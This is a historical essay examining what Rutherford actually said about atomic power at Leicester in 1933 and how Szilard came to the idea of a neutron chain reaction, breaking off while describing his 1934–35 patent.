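# What Rutherford said about atomic energy in 1933, and how Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction

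## What did physicists know about nuclear energy before September 1933?

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that the idea of getting power from transforming atoms was "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that year and was living in London, later said that a report of the speech set him thinking, and that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him at a traffic light. In a chain reaction, each nuclear reaction releases the particles that cause the next one, and both reactors and atomic bombs depend on this process. Writers have often told the two episodes as one story, in which an expert dismissed atomic power shortly before someone else saw how to produce it.

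In September 1933 Rutherford, a New Zealander, was 62 and had run the Cavendish, Cambridge University's physics laboratory, since 1919. In *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, Kragh (2012) picks out three of his achievements: the theory of radioactive decay (1902), the discovery of the nucleus (1911) and the first artificial change of one element into another (1919). Szilard, who was 35, said in *Creative Intelligence and Society* (1946), a lecture on the history of atomic research, that he had done no work in nuclear physics before he took up experiments with neutrons. He began those experiments some months after Rutherford's speech.

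### The energy in the nucleus

An atom is mostly empty. Nearly all its mass is in a tiny, positively charged nucleus, with light, negatively charged electrons around it. Rutherford worked this out from an experiment in which Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles (helium nuclei, which some radioactive elements give off) at very thin gold foil. About one in 20,000 was deflected through a large angle (MacGregor, 2011, *Ernest Rutherford*), and Rutherford argued that only a single encounter with a concentrated charge could deflect a particle that far. He calculated that the nucleus was about 10,000 times narrower than the atom.

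Burning rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and leaves their nuclei unchanged. Physicists measure the energy of single reactions in electron volts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Burning one carbon atom releases a few eV, while a radium nucleus releases several million when it emits an alpha particle. Szilard put the difference at a factor of a million, in round figures. Much of it is due to distance. The particles in a nucleus are tens of thousands of times closer together than the atoms in a molecule, and the energy between two electric charges is inversely proportional to the distance between them. The force that binds the nucleus is even stronger than the electric force at that range.

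For thirty years Rutherford had known roughly how much energy atoms stored. In *Radioactive Change* (1903), he and Soddy calculated that a gram of radium must give out at least 100 million calories over its whole life. Hydrogen and oxygen, which release more energy for their weight than any other chemical combination known, give out about 4,000 calories for each gram of water they form. Rutherford and Soddy concluded that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. They saw no reason why only radioactive elements should store this much energy, and thought it probable that all atoms did.

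Physicists could not speed up the release of energy from radium, half of which decays in about 1,500 years by Szilard's figure. Rutherford and Soddy estimated that a gram gave about 15,000 calories a year, enough to bring 150 grams of water from freezing to boiling. Rutherford did wonder whether a faster release could be triggered. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* relates that he playfully told one writer that a proper detonator might send an "explosive wave of atomic disintegration" through all matter, destroying the globe and leaving helium behind.

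Bombardment was the nearest thing to a trigger that anyone had found. In 1919 Rutherford showed that an alpha particle could knock a proton, the nucleus of hydrogen, out of a nitrogen nucleus. This was transmutation, the change of one element into another, and a single event of this type could release energy. Patrick Blackett later photographed the tracks at the Cavendish, and a hit appeared as a fork. Szilard noted that for every forked track there were thousands without a fork, where the alpha particle had slowed to a stop.

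### Lithium, and a gain of 160 times

John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two of Rutherford's researchers, replaced the radioactive source with a machine. It stripped hydrogen down to protons and accelerated them down a vacuum tube, through as much as 300,000 volts by the account in Physics Today's *splitting the atom*. The theorist George Gamow had calculated that protons at such voltages would sometimes get into a nucleus in spite of the electrical repulsion between the two. On 14 April 1932 they aimed the beam at lithium and saw flashes on a screen of zinc sulphide. Each flash marked the arrival of an alpha particle. A lithium nucleus had taken in a proton and split into two helium nuclei:

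lithium-7 + proton → helium-4 + helium-4 + energy

The energy comes from mass. By modern measurements, a lithium-7 atom and a hydrogen atom together weigh 8.0238 atomic mass units, and two helium atoms weigh 8.0052. By Einstein's E = mc², the missing 0.0186 units are equivalent to about 17 million eV (17 MeV), roughly four million times the energy released when a carbon atom burns.

Cockcroft explained the energy balance to reporters, and a London dispatch in the Christchurch *Press*, *Experiments with Atoms* (1932), preserves his figures. Lithium began to break up with the machine at a little over 100,000 volts. The helium came out with 100 to 160 times the energy of the protons going in. But only one proton in 10,000,000 produced a break-up. Taking 100,000 eV for each proton and the upper figure of 160, which gives 16 MeV per hit and sits close to the modern value, the account runs:

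- Energy in: 10,000,000 protons × 100,000 eV = 1,000,000,000,000 eV
- Energy out: 1 hit × 16,000,000 eV = 16,000,000 eV
- Energy out divided by energy in: 0.000016, or about 1 part in 62,500

So the process lost more than 99.99 per cent of the energy in the beam, not counting the power used by the pumps and transformers. To break even, one proton in 160 would have had to split a nucleus. Edward Andrade, professor of physics in London, gave the same reporters a lower hit rate. He compared the experiment to a blind air raid in which one bomb in 100,000,000 hits an arsenal, which makes the return ten times smaller. Almost all the energy is lost on either figure, and the two men need not have disagreed, because the hit rate rises steeply with voltage.

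The factor of 160 was therefore correct only for the one proton that hit, not for the whole beam. *Reynolds's Illustrated News*, a Sunday paper, missed this distinction and reported on 1 May 1932 that the electrical power available to mankind "may be multiplied 160 times". The next day, The New York Times published *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932), whose headline also mentioned the one success in 10,000,000. The 60 per cent figure probably comes from an error in reporting Cockcroft. In *Experiments with Atoms* he speaks of turning 100,000 volts into 160,000, but a factor of 160 would give 16,000,000. He also said there that the statement would be strictly true only if every atom broke up.

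Few protons hit a nucleus because most lost their energy first. A proton is charged, so it pulls electrons off atoms as it passes through matter. In air it loses about 35 eV for each electron it frees, so a proton of 100,000 eV can free fewer than 3,000 before it runs out of energy. Solid lithium slows protons in the same way. The nucleus is also a small target. If it is 10,000 times narrower than the atom, it covers one hundred-millionth of the atom's cross-section, and it repels the few protons that head straight for it.

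A stronger beam would not have helped, since doubling the number of protons doubles both the hits and the energy used. Alpha particles, the only other projectiles physicists had in early 1932 that could break a nucleus, lose their energy to electrons in the same way.

### The neutron, and what a chain reaction would need

James Chadwick discovered the neutron at the Cavendish Laboratory in 1932. Walther Bothe and Herbert Becker in Germany had found that beryllium gave off a very penetrating radiation when alpha particles struck it, and they thought the radiation was gamma rays (high-energy X-rays). In Paris, Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot put paraffin wax in its path and saw protons fly out. Chadwick (1932), in *The Existence of a Neutron*, showed that gamma rays could not have knocked out these protons, because each ray would have needed about 50 MeV and the reaction in beryllium could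 supply at most 14 MeV. The results made sense if the radiation consisted of particles with about the mass of a proton and no charge. Rutherford had discussed such a particle in a 1920 lecture, and his laboratory had searched for it on and off since then.

A neutron has no charge, so it hardly disturbs electrons. An alpha particle from polonium starts with 5.25 MeV, enough to free about 150,000 electrons, and stops within a few centimetres of air. Chadwick reports an estimate that a neutron frees at most one electron in three metres of air. An inch of lead absorbed or deflected only 13 per cent of his neutrons. A neutron may bounce off several nuclei and slow down, but it keeps going until it escapes or a nucleus captures it. Nuclei do not repel it electrically. Norman Feather, working alongside Chadwick, had already found cases where a neutron broke up a nitrogen nucleus.

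Neutrons have no charge, which removes the cause of the loss in the lithium experiment, but they had to be made before they could be used to produce power. Chadwick knew only two good sources, beryllium and boron bombarded with alpha particles; fluorine and magnesium gave less than one per cent of beryllium's effect. Because alpha particles are charged, nearly all of them came to rest in the beryllium without producing anything. The yield was tiny. With his source three centimetres from the counter, Chadwick recorded about four recoiling nitrogen atoms a minute, though many more neutrons passed through without striking anything. In 1933, making each neutron therefore meant wasting the energy of many alpha particles, and a scheme that used one neutron for each reaction would have lost energy much as the lithium experiment did.

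The way out is to pay for the first neutron only. Suppose some nucleus, on absorbing a neutron, released energy and gave out two neutrons, and suppose each of those found another nucleus of the same kind:

| Step | Reactions in this step | Neutrons afterwards | Reactions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

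Using the lithium figures for illustration, suppose the first neutron takes a million million eV to produce, each reaction releases 16 MeV, and the number of neutrons doubles at each step. Ten steps would release 1.6 per cent of the energy put in. Sixteen steps, with 65,535 reactions, would release slightly more than was put in, and the total released would then roughly double with each step until the material ran short or flew apart. After eighty steps there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in 24 grams of carbon.

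Chemists already used the term "chain reaction". Szilard gives the example of hydrogen and chlorine gas, in which a chlorine atom splits a hydrogen molecule and frees a hydrogen atom, which then splits a chlorine molecule and frees a chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. This chain continues without branching. A growing nuclear chain needs a nucleus that emits more than one neutron for each one it absorbs, and enough of those neutrons must reach another such nucleus before they escape or other material absorbs them. If each reaction releases two neutrons and half of them are lost, the chain only just sustains itself, and it dies out if more than half are lost.

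In September 1933 nobody knew of a nucleus that would supply the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Chadwick had considered whether some elements, such as potassium, might emit neutrons spontaneously, but had found no evidence that they did. Fission, the splitting of uranium that does supply the extra neutrons, was discovered more than five years later.

### Atomic power in fiction and in the newspapers

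The public had been hearing about atomic energy for a generation by then, much of it from H. G. Wells. His novel *The World Set Free* (1914) took its physics from the previous decade's work on radioactivity. The opening of the chapter *The New Source of Energy* names Rutherford and Soddy among the scientists who had raised the problem of tapping the atom's internal energy, and has a fictional scientist, Holsten, solve it in 1933. In the novel, practical use takes another twenty years, and war follows, in which aircraft drop what Wells called atomic bombs on the great cities.

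Wells's weapon works differently from a real atomic bomb. In *The Last War* it is a lump of an invented element, Carolinum. Tearing off a celluloid stud lets in air, which activates a substance that makes the outer layer of the lump decay. The bomb is a "continuing explosive" that keeps exploding, whereas earlier explosives exploded in an instant. Wells had imagined a way to speed up radioactive decay, which nobody could do with radium. His date of 1933 was a lucky guess. Szilard read the book in 1932 and, by his own account, did not think at the time that it had much to do with reality.

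When the lithium news broke, the papers could fit it into a familiar story. *Wings Over Europe*, a play about a young scientist who threatens to blow up England with atomic energy, was just opening in London. According to New Zealand Geographic, James Crowther of the *Manchester Guardian*, the journalist whom the Cavendish trusted with its news, was away in Copenhagen, and *Reynolds's* got the story on a tip-off. Its headline was "Science's Greatest Discovery". The *Sunday Express* then assured readers that the world was "still safe" (Monk, 2004, *A Light Blue victory*). The *Daily Mirror* accepted splitting the atom "so long as it does not explode". After a fortnight, Time magazine complained of "hazy ideas and inaccurate terms". More sober publications were hopeful too. In an editor's note to *Atomic Energy—is it Nearer?*, in August 1932, Scientific American allowed that the news might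 turn out to be of "inestimable significance" to the world at large.

Rutherford had some part in this. *Reynolds's* showed him its story before printing it, and he approved it in a few words. New Zealand Geographic gives them as "fairly correct". *Atom-Splitting*, a 1937 *Otago Daily Times* article on the reminiscences of the journalist Tom Clarke, gives them as "generally correct" and places the scene at a Royal Academy banquet late on the Saturday night. A few words written on a proof at a banquet are weak evidence that he endorsed the claim about electrical power, and within weeks he was publicly denying it. In the dispatch of 27 May, *Experiments with Atoms*, he said that the work had so far yielded nothing of immediate commercial value, because each particle that gained energy required millions of others to make it effective. Cockcroft agreed about the results so far, but he was more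 hopeful about the future. He told the reporters he believed that if anyone ever developed an economic process, it would come along the lines of this research.

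## What did Rutherford say at Leicester, and what did he mean?

On Monday 11 September 1933, Rutherford opened a discussion on transmutation in Section A of the British Association, its section for mathematics and physics. He had opened a similar discussion in 1907, also in Leicester, when Lord Kelvin was still unconvinced that radium atoms change into other atoms. This time he reviewed a quarter of a century of results. Later in the discussion, Cockcroft and Walton described a machine that now gave protons an energy of 700,000 eV, and Mark Oliphant described firing heavy hydrogen nuclei at lithium.

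The speech seems to survive only in reports. Writers who quote it cite newspapers, the journal *Nature* or the physicist A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, but no transcript. Nearly all the reports contain the word "moonshine", but they differ about what Rutherford applied it to, and that determines whether he was mistaken.

### Six versions of the remark

The version with the most physics comes from The Times of 12 September. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes it at some length. Rutherford conceded that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said that "on the average" nobody could expect a gain. He called the method "very poor and inefficient", and said that people who hoped to get power from "the transformation of the atoms" were talking moonshine. The passage is in the past tense because the reporter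 put Rutherford's words into indirect speech, so even this version is a paraphrase, though probably a close one.

*Nature* published its account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), on 16 September, signed A. F. It is a summary and covers this point briefly. According to A. F., Rutherford gave a "timely word of warning" to those who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations, because such expectations are "the merest moonshine". "Timely" is clearly A. F.'s comment, and "merest" may be too.

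Two New York papers reported the speech the next morning. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, quotes the front page of The New York Times. In that version, Rutherford applies the word "moonshine" to anyone who says we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The *New York Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". *Moonshine Quotes*, a web collection from Today in Science History, gives a version that doesn't limit the claim to present means and calls the energy from breaking down the atom "a very poor kind of thing". The site credits this wording to The Times and also, by way of a 1985 textbook, to the *Herald Tribune*. The wording doesn't match the Times passage that Backreaction quotes, so the *Herald Tribune* is more likely the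 source.

New Zealand newspapers received one sentence by cable. It appears in the *Otago Daily Times*' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) and, credited to the United Press Association, in the *Ashburton Guardian*. It describes the hope that splitting the atom would release the energy of nature as one that experiments "had proved to be moonshine". It also reports Rutherford as announcing that physicists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents, which they had not done. The number is probably a garbled version of a passage in which, judging by *Nature*, he mentioned that chemists had identified eighty-odd elements. This error makes the sentence poor evidence for a fine distinction.

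A longer dispatch, the *Otago Daily Times*' *Beliefs Shattered* (1933), repeats the moonshine sentence and adds Rutherford's hope that in a few years scientists would have some idea of what atoms are and how they work. The wording that probably comes from the *Herald Tribune* ends with almost the same hope, so both reports seem to record something Rutherford actually said.

Only Eve's version contains a forecast for all time. In Eve's biography of Rutherford, Rutherford tells the meeting that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and that he believes "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The word "moonshine" does not appear. Eve presents the passage as direct quotation but names no source, and he published it six years after the speech. He may have copied it from a 1933 newspaper, but until someone finds that report, Eve is the only source for the word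 "ever".

| Part of the remark | Versions that contain it |
|---|---|
| The word "moonshine" | The Times, The New York Times, *Herald Tribune*, New Zealand cable, *Nature* |
| Looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms | The Times, *Herald Tribune*, *Nature* |
| "Very poor" as a description of the energy or the method | The Times, *Herald Tribune* |
| No gain "on the average" | The Times |
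| A limit to present means and present knowledge | The New York Times |
| "Not likely ever" | Eve |

The best-attested statement is that anyone who looks for a source of power in the transformation of atoms is talking moonshine. Three reports give it in nearly the same form within five days, though their agreement counts for less if the reporters shared notes or agency copy, as they may have done. Only one report limits the claim to present knowledge, but it is good evidence because it was in print the next morning. Rutherford could have said both things. He had talked to reporters after the lithium experiment in 1932, and if he did so again at Leicester, he might have added the limit in answer to a question. Nothing in the reports confirms this guess.

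A reader's idea of Rutherford will depend on which version they know. The New York Times version was true, because in September 1933 nobody had the means or the knowledge to use atomic energy. In the Times version Rutherford condemns a method, and that judgment has also held up, since no power station runs on protons fired at lithium. Eve's version was wrong, since nuclear power stations were supplying electricity within twenty-five years. The best-attested sentence is harder to judge, because it sets no date and because "the transformation of the atoms" could mean the proton reactions Rutherford had just described or every possible nuclear reaction, including those not yet discovered.

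People already disagreed about this on the day the story appeared. The Associated Press collected reactions from American scientists, which Badash and colleagues summarise from the *Herald Tribune*. Isidor Rabi and Victor La Mer of Columbia University and Samuel Lind of the University of Minnesota agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, responded to Rutherford's judgement on beams. He was unsure of ultimate success but thought it "purely a matter of marksmanship", and meant to keep raising the share of shots that hit their target. H. H. Sheldon of New York University responded to Rutherford's forecast, and would not believe that the discovery of new fundamental principles had ended.

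### Where the remark came in the speech

*Atomic Transmutation* follows the order of Rutherford's survey, so it gives some idea of what he discussed before he turned to atomic power. He began with radioactivity and the nucleus, then covered the alpha particles that knocked protons out of nitrogen, and then beryllium and its neutrons. The report describes what neutrons do to oxygen and nitrogen, and predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research". It then describes machines that accelerate particles by high voltage. Because some particles get through a nucleus's electrical barrier even at low voltages, intense streams of them might succeed in transmuting nuclei. The next sentence is the warning about moonshine, which is the last thing A. F. reports from the address.

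Low voltages matter for power because a lithium nucleus releases about 17 MeV when it splits, however little energy the proton brings. With protons of 1,000,000 eV, one in 17 would have to split a nucleus for the energy released to match the energy of the beam. With protons of 20,000 eV, one in 850 would be enough. Rutherford's laboratory was already working towards lower voltages, and Eve prints a 1933 letter in which he reported that transmutation was easy to detect at 60,000 or 70,000 volts. Someone in the audience might well have concluded that low-voltage beams would soon lead to cheap power.

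Slower protons would not help, because they get through the barrier far less often. According to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford explained in a January 1936 lecture that protons of a million volts cause far more transmutations than protons of 20,000 volts, and that only about one proton in 100,000,000 succeeds. Even if the 20,000-volt beam achieved that rate, it would return only about one part in 118,000 of its energy.

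So Rutherford's remark was probably a response to the hope raised in the sentence before it. This is the best evidence for reading it narrowly, and the Times version supports it, since there too the remark follows a sentence about protons and refers to "this way" of obtaining energy. But the passage was about where the work might lead, so Rutherford was judging the prospects of beams as well as their performance to date. The order of the speech also allows a broader reading. He had already discussed the neutron by the time he turned to atomic power, and a warning at the end of a survey may apply to everything in it. A. F. was also compressing a long address into two pages of *Nature*, so sentences that are adjacent in print may have been spoken some minutes apart.

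### What he said before and after

Over three decades Rutherford usually tied his doubts to what physicists knew at the time. In his textbook *Radio-Activity* (1904), he wrote that if anyone ever found a way to control the rate at which radioactive elements break up, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy. Ten years later, in a lecture to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, he discussed the atomic bombs in Wells's new novel and said that controlling the rate of breakup did "not at present seem at all promising".

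He said more to a reporter in Auckland that August, in an interview the *New Zealand Herald* published as *Radio Activity*. He called Wells's idea "a dream of the future" and said nobody had the slightest evidence that anything could alter the rate of radioactive change. Extreme heat and cold had apparently made no difference. He thought a substance with the properties of Wells's bombs did not seem possible at the moment. He added that a pound of the gas that radium gives off would release energy at a rate of 10,000 horsepower and melt any container. With enough of the gas, he speculated, it might not be altogether impossible to build something like the heat ray in Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

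Rutherford was less forthcoming with a London interviewer in 1923. *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper report of the conversation, says he doubted that we could tame the atom to the point where it does all our work. The wording is the journalist's and includes no reason or date.

The statement closest in time to Leicester is a broadcast lecture on transmutation, which the *Hokitika Guardian* (1933) reported on 30 November. Rutherford said there seemed "little prospect" of obtaining a new source of power "by these processes". He also dismissed the popular fear that transmutation might set off an explosion and destroy the universe. This is a milder form of the opinion in The Times, and it is again about particular processes. It fits poorly with Eve's "ever", because if Rutherford had just told the British Association that atomic power would probably never come, he could have repeated it on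 the radio, and the newspaper does not report that he did.

By 1936 Rutherford was prepared to say that slow neutrons might change the position. Two years earlier Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had begun bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and they found that slow neutrons caused transmutations much more readily than fast ones. In the January lecture, which commemorated the steam engineer James Watt, Rutherford described the poor return from proton beams and then said that this discovery "opens up new possibilities". The difficulty was to produce many slow neutrons without spending much energy. For the moment, he added, only natural radioactive substances gave a net gain of energy, and that gain was too small to be useful.

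That states the problem accurately, but Rutherford did not mention the solution, a reaction that produces its own neutrons. His last book, *The Newer Alchemy* (1937), grew out of a lecture at Newnham College, Cambridge, on 28 November 1936, according to Campbell's *Quotes By and About Rutherford*. Badash and colleagues note that he made essentially the same argument there about lithium bombarded by deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. He died in October 1937, fourteen months before the discovery of fission.

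The words in The New York Times sound like Rutherford, though this doesn't prove he spoke them. He used "at present" and "at the moment" in his statements of 1914 and 1936. The word "ever" appears only in 1904, when he was describing what would follow if someone succeeded.

### Did he play the danger down on purpose?

The historian John Jenkin offered a different explanation in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?* (2011). According to Backreaction, Jenkin thought Rutherford knew there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon and the war that would come with it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not believe his Leicester remark, so it makes little sense to judge it as a forecast.

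The fear is well documented. At a public meeting in February 1916, Rutherford said that a pound of matter held as much energy as a hundred million pounds of coal, and he hoped that nobody would learn to release it until mankind had learned to live in peace. Badash and colleagues also tell a story in which Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, at a Royal Society social event in about 1930 and suggested that experiments on nuclear transformations might some day matter to the country's defence. The story appeared in Ronald Clark's *The Birth of the Bomb* (1961), and in 1971 Clark wrote to Badash that Hankey had confirmed it to him. It seems to rest on Hankey's memory of a conversation some thirty years earlier. Hankey took the remark as a sign of real intuition, but Badash and colleagues are not sure that it was more than idle chatter.

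If the story is true, it shows that Rutherford thought a military use possible and was willing to tell a senior official so. But the conversation took place about two years before Chadwick identified the neutron and before Cockcroft and Walton split lithium, so it cannot show what Rutherford thought neutrons might do. It also doesn't contradict the Leicester remark, because Rutherford could have believed both that the subject might one day matter to the army and that no known method would give useful power. Jenkin's thesis needs stronger evidence, such as a private statement from 1933 or later in which Rutherford considered atomic energy likely while denying it in public.

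A private remark suggests the opposite. In January 1922 Rutherford told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration. He reasoned that if it were feasible, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." This is only modest evidence of his views in 1933. He said it a decade before the neutron was discovered, and the planet's age is a better argument against a runaway explosion in ordinary matter than against a machine that someone designs.

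The Watt lecture is a much bigger problem for Jenkin. If Rutherford's policy was to hide the promise of neutrons, it is hard to see why he would tell a public audience in 1936 that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities for energy, name the one thing missing, a way to produce them with little energy, and let *Nature* print it that same month. Jenkin's defenders could point out that Rutherford closed on a discouraging note, but he had still given other physicists a strong hint about what to look for.

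Later that year, in another lecture, Rutherford complained of "loose and uninformed talk" about the dangers of unrestricted science. He might have said this whether he was hiding a danger or thought the talk was nonsense, so the remark does not help decide between the two. Badash and colleagues suggest a more ordinary motive for his Leicester statement: wild speculation annoyed him. The newspapers had given him plenty of cause since the lithium experiment, and the press picked up most of its science for the year at the British Association's meeting, so he could count on a blunt sentence there being widely reported.

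Backreaction offers a simpler reading, that Rutherford was talking about reactions set off by a proton beam. Trying to get power that way is about as efficient as making antimatter in an accelerator to fuel an engine. He was right about that, and he had been saying much the same since May 1932. This reading explains the Times and New York Times versions without assuming he had a hidden purpose, and on the present evidence it is the better explanation.

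Rutherford was not necessarily right about everything the best-attested version of his remark could cover. In 1934 someone asked the Soviet physicist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. The physicist Rudolf Peierls later recalled Landau answering that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if somebody one day found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". None of the six versions of the Leicester remark includes an exception for such a reaction.

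## How did Szilard arrive at the chain reaction, and what did he patent?

In 1934, the year Landau gave that answer, Szilard was applying for patents on the kind of reaction Landau described. He later dated the idea to autumn 1933, but no known document from that year records it. The earliest dated evidence is a provisional patent application he filed in London on 12 March 1934, six months after the Leicester speech. The story of the traffic light comes from his own accounts in 1946 and 1960.

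### The date of the idea

In his 1946 lecture, Szilard said he remembered "very clearly" that the thought came to him in October 1933, as he waited for a traffic light in Southampton Row. He also said that the British Association had met "a week or two earlier". These statements conflict, because two weeks after the speech was 25 September, so he had either the month or the interval slightly wrong.

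Szilard told the story twice more in 1960, and both versions survive in a file of typescripts, *England 1933*. One is a draft for a book, in which the idea comes to him while he is strolling through London "in the Fall of 1933", with no mention of a traffic light. In the other, the transcript of a tape recording, he says he was in London about the time of the British Association meeting, which he guesses "must have been August or September or October 1933". He says he read about the speech, walked the streets thinking about it and stopped at a red light, but he doesn't say how many days this took.

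His widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, and Kathleen Winsor edited the tape for publication as *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968). They replaced his guess with "the British Association meeting in September 1933". The date is correct for the meeting, but a reader can easily take it as the date of the idea too. Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987) and Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* both put the crossing on one day in September.

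Szilard named no day in any of these accounts. The usual date, 12 September, seems to come from Richard Rhodes, who opened *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) with Szilard waiting at the kerb on that Tuesday, a cool, dull morning after a little rain. The Times printed its report of the speech that morning, so Szilard could not have read it there any earlier. If Rhodes's date is right, Szilard read the report and had the idea within hours of its publication. Rhodes may well be right about the weather, but that isn't evidence that Szilard was in Southampton Row that day. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the same day but the wrong year, which puts the idea a year before the speech.

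The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, preferred early October. Of two versions of Szilard's story, one in which he has the idea at once and another in which he frets over the problem for weeks, she found the second more plausible, particularly because a heavy cold had kept him from attending Rutherford's lecture. She called her choice surmise. The cold is weak evidence, because it is missing from the 1946 lecture and from both 1960 versions. Szilard does describe a bad cold in *Reminiscences*, but he caught it in Princeton in January 1939. Jardine may have had another account in mind, or the 1939 cold may have been mixed into the 1933 story.

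There is still a case for October, because the 1946 lecture is the oldest account and the only one to give an interval. Late September or early October is therefore the best guess, though it relies on a thirteen-year-old memory. The place is also uncertain. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit from the archive that holds his papers, puts him at the corner of High Holborn but says the exact spot is unknown. Rhodes and Hargittai put him at Russell Square, the other end of the street.

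### The reasoning

The 1946 lecture also has the fullest account of how Szilard arrived at the idea. He was wondering whether Rutherford was right when it struck him that neutrons, unlike alpha particles, do not lose their energy by ionising matter. He then addressed the difficulty of making neutrons. If some element captured a neutron and emitted further neutrons, he reasoned, "we might have something like a chain reaction".

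Szilard's account of the idea had become more exact by 1960. In that version, he thinks at the kerb of an element that emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and realises that it must be "assembled in sufficiently large mass". The need for a minimum mass is a central point of his patent applications, and he may have mistakenly remembered an idea from 1934 as part of what he thought of in 1933. In both versions, he knew of no such element and did not see how to look for one.

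Around the end of 1933, Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie found in Paris that alpha particles could make ordinary elements radioactive. Szilard expected neutrons to do the same, which would give him a way to detect them. An experimenter could put a piece of iodine in their way and measure the radioactivity it acquired, which falls by half in about 25 minutes. Szilard spent the spring of 1934 at the Strand Palace Hotel thinking up experiments, much of the time in the bath, where he would stay from about nine until the maid knocked at noon to ask whether he was all right.

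The closest thing to an early statement of Szilard's reasoning is the *Affidavit of Leo Szilard*, a sworn statement to the United States Patent Office from October 1938. In it he explained why neutrons should be good at making elements radioactive. Neutron sources were weak, but the neutrons' long range in a thick target can more than make up for their small number and produce a noticeable effect. The affidavit supported a patent on radioactive elements, so he had no reason to mention chain reactions, Rutherford or a traffic light.

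### Beryllium

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the atomic masses published at the time, a beryllium nucleus was heavier than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could split into. It should therefore have broken apart and released energy, yet beryllium is stable. Szilard supposed that something held the nucleus together until a neutron "tickled" it, and that one neutron would then go in and two would come out.

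The published mass of helium was wrong. By modern values, in atomic mass units:

- Beryllium-9: 9.0122
- Two helium-4 atoms and a neutron: 8.0052 + 1.0087 = 9.0139

Beryllium is lighter than its parts, two helium nuclei and a neutron, by 0.0017 units, so breaking it up takes about 1.6 MeV. Because helium counts twice, an error of one part in 4,700 in its mass is enough to make the breakup appear to release energy. A fast neutron can supply the energy needed and free a second neutron, but the two then share what is left, and the chain soon stops. Hans Bethe later found the mistake, which relieved others as well as Szilard. Szilard said that physicists would not have known where to begin if a nucleus could disintegrate but didn't.

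Szilard told Blackett that they ought to get a large mass of beryllium and see whether it would sustain a chain reaction. Beryllium was expensive and almost unobtainable. As Szilard recalled, Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though a Russian physicist might get the money from his government. The physicist G. P. Thomson showed no enthusiasm either.

Szilard then decided that he should test all 92 elements. The work would be dull, and he wanted money to build apparatus and hire someone to do it. Since chemists at least knew the term "chain reaction", he went to Chaim Weizmann, the Zionist leader and distinguished chemist. Weizmann understood him and asked how much he needed. Szilard said £2,000. Weizmann consulted the chemist Michael Polanyi, who thought the experiment should be done, but Szilard heard nothing more until he met Weizmann again in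 Washington in late 1945, after Hiroshima. Weizmann told him that he had tried to raise the money and failed.

Szilard recounted these conversations from memory, but letters from the time support the general picture. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), drew on such papers and found that leading British physicists thought the proposed chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted patents to make money, and disliked his proposals for secrecy. In 1935 Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves.

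Physicists took some of Szilard's work seriously. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, used the hospital's radium to show that gamma rays drive neutrons out of beryllium. They also found a chemical way to separate newly radioactive atoms from the rest of a sample. This work led to a fellowship at Oxford, and in 1936 the Royal Society Mond Laboratory in Cambridge wrote to invite him to talk about slow neutrons.

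### The chain-reaction patent

Szilard filed several patent applications from March 1934. The one that became patent 630,726 dates from June, and he added to it in July and completed it in April 1935. An undated typescript draft, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, is more explicit than the published text and distinguishes three kinds of chain.

In the first, ordinary neutrons alone sustain the reaction. This requires what Szilard called a metastable element, one heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. He named uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles, and beryllium because of its published mass. Szilard told an inquirer in 1957 that the March 1934 application had contained a similar passage. It is missing from the published patent, and it isn't clear whether he or the patent examiners removed it. The encyclopedia entry *Szilard, Leo* reports that the physicist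 Eugene Wigner also remembered such references in 1941.

In the second kind, two neutral particles of different mass take turns. The published patent relies on this kind and gives an example that uses a double neutron, a particle made of two neutrons:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

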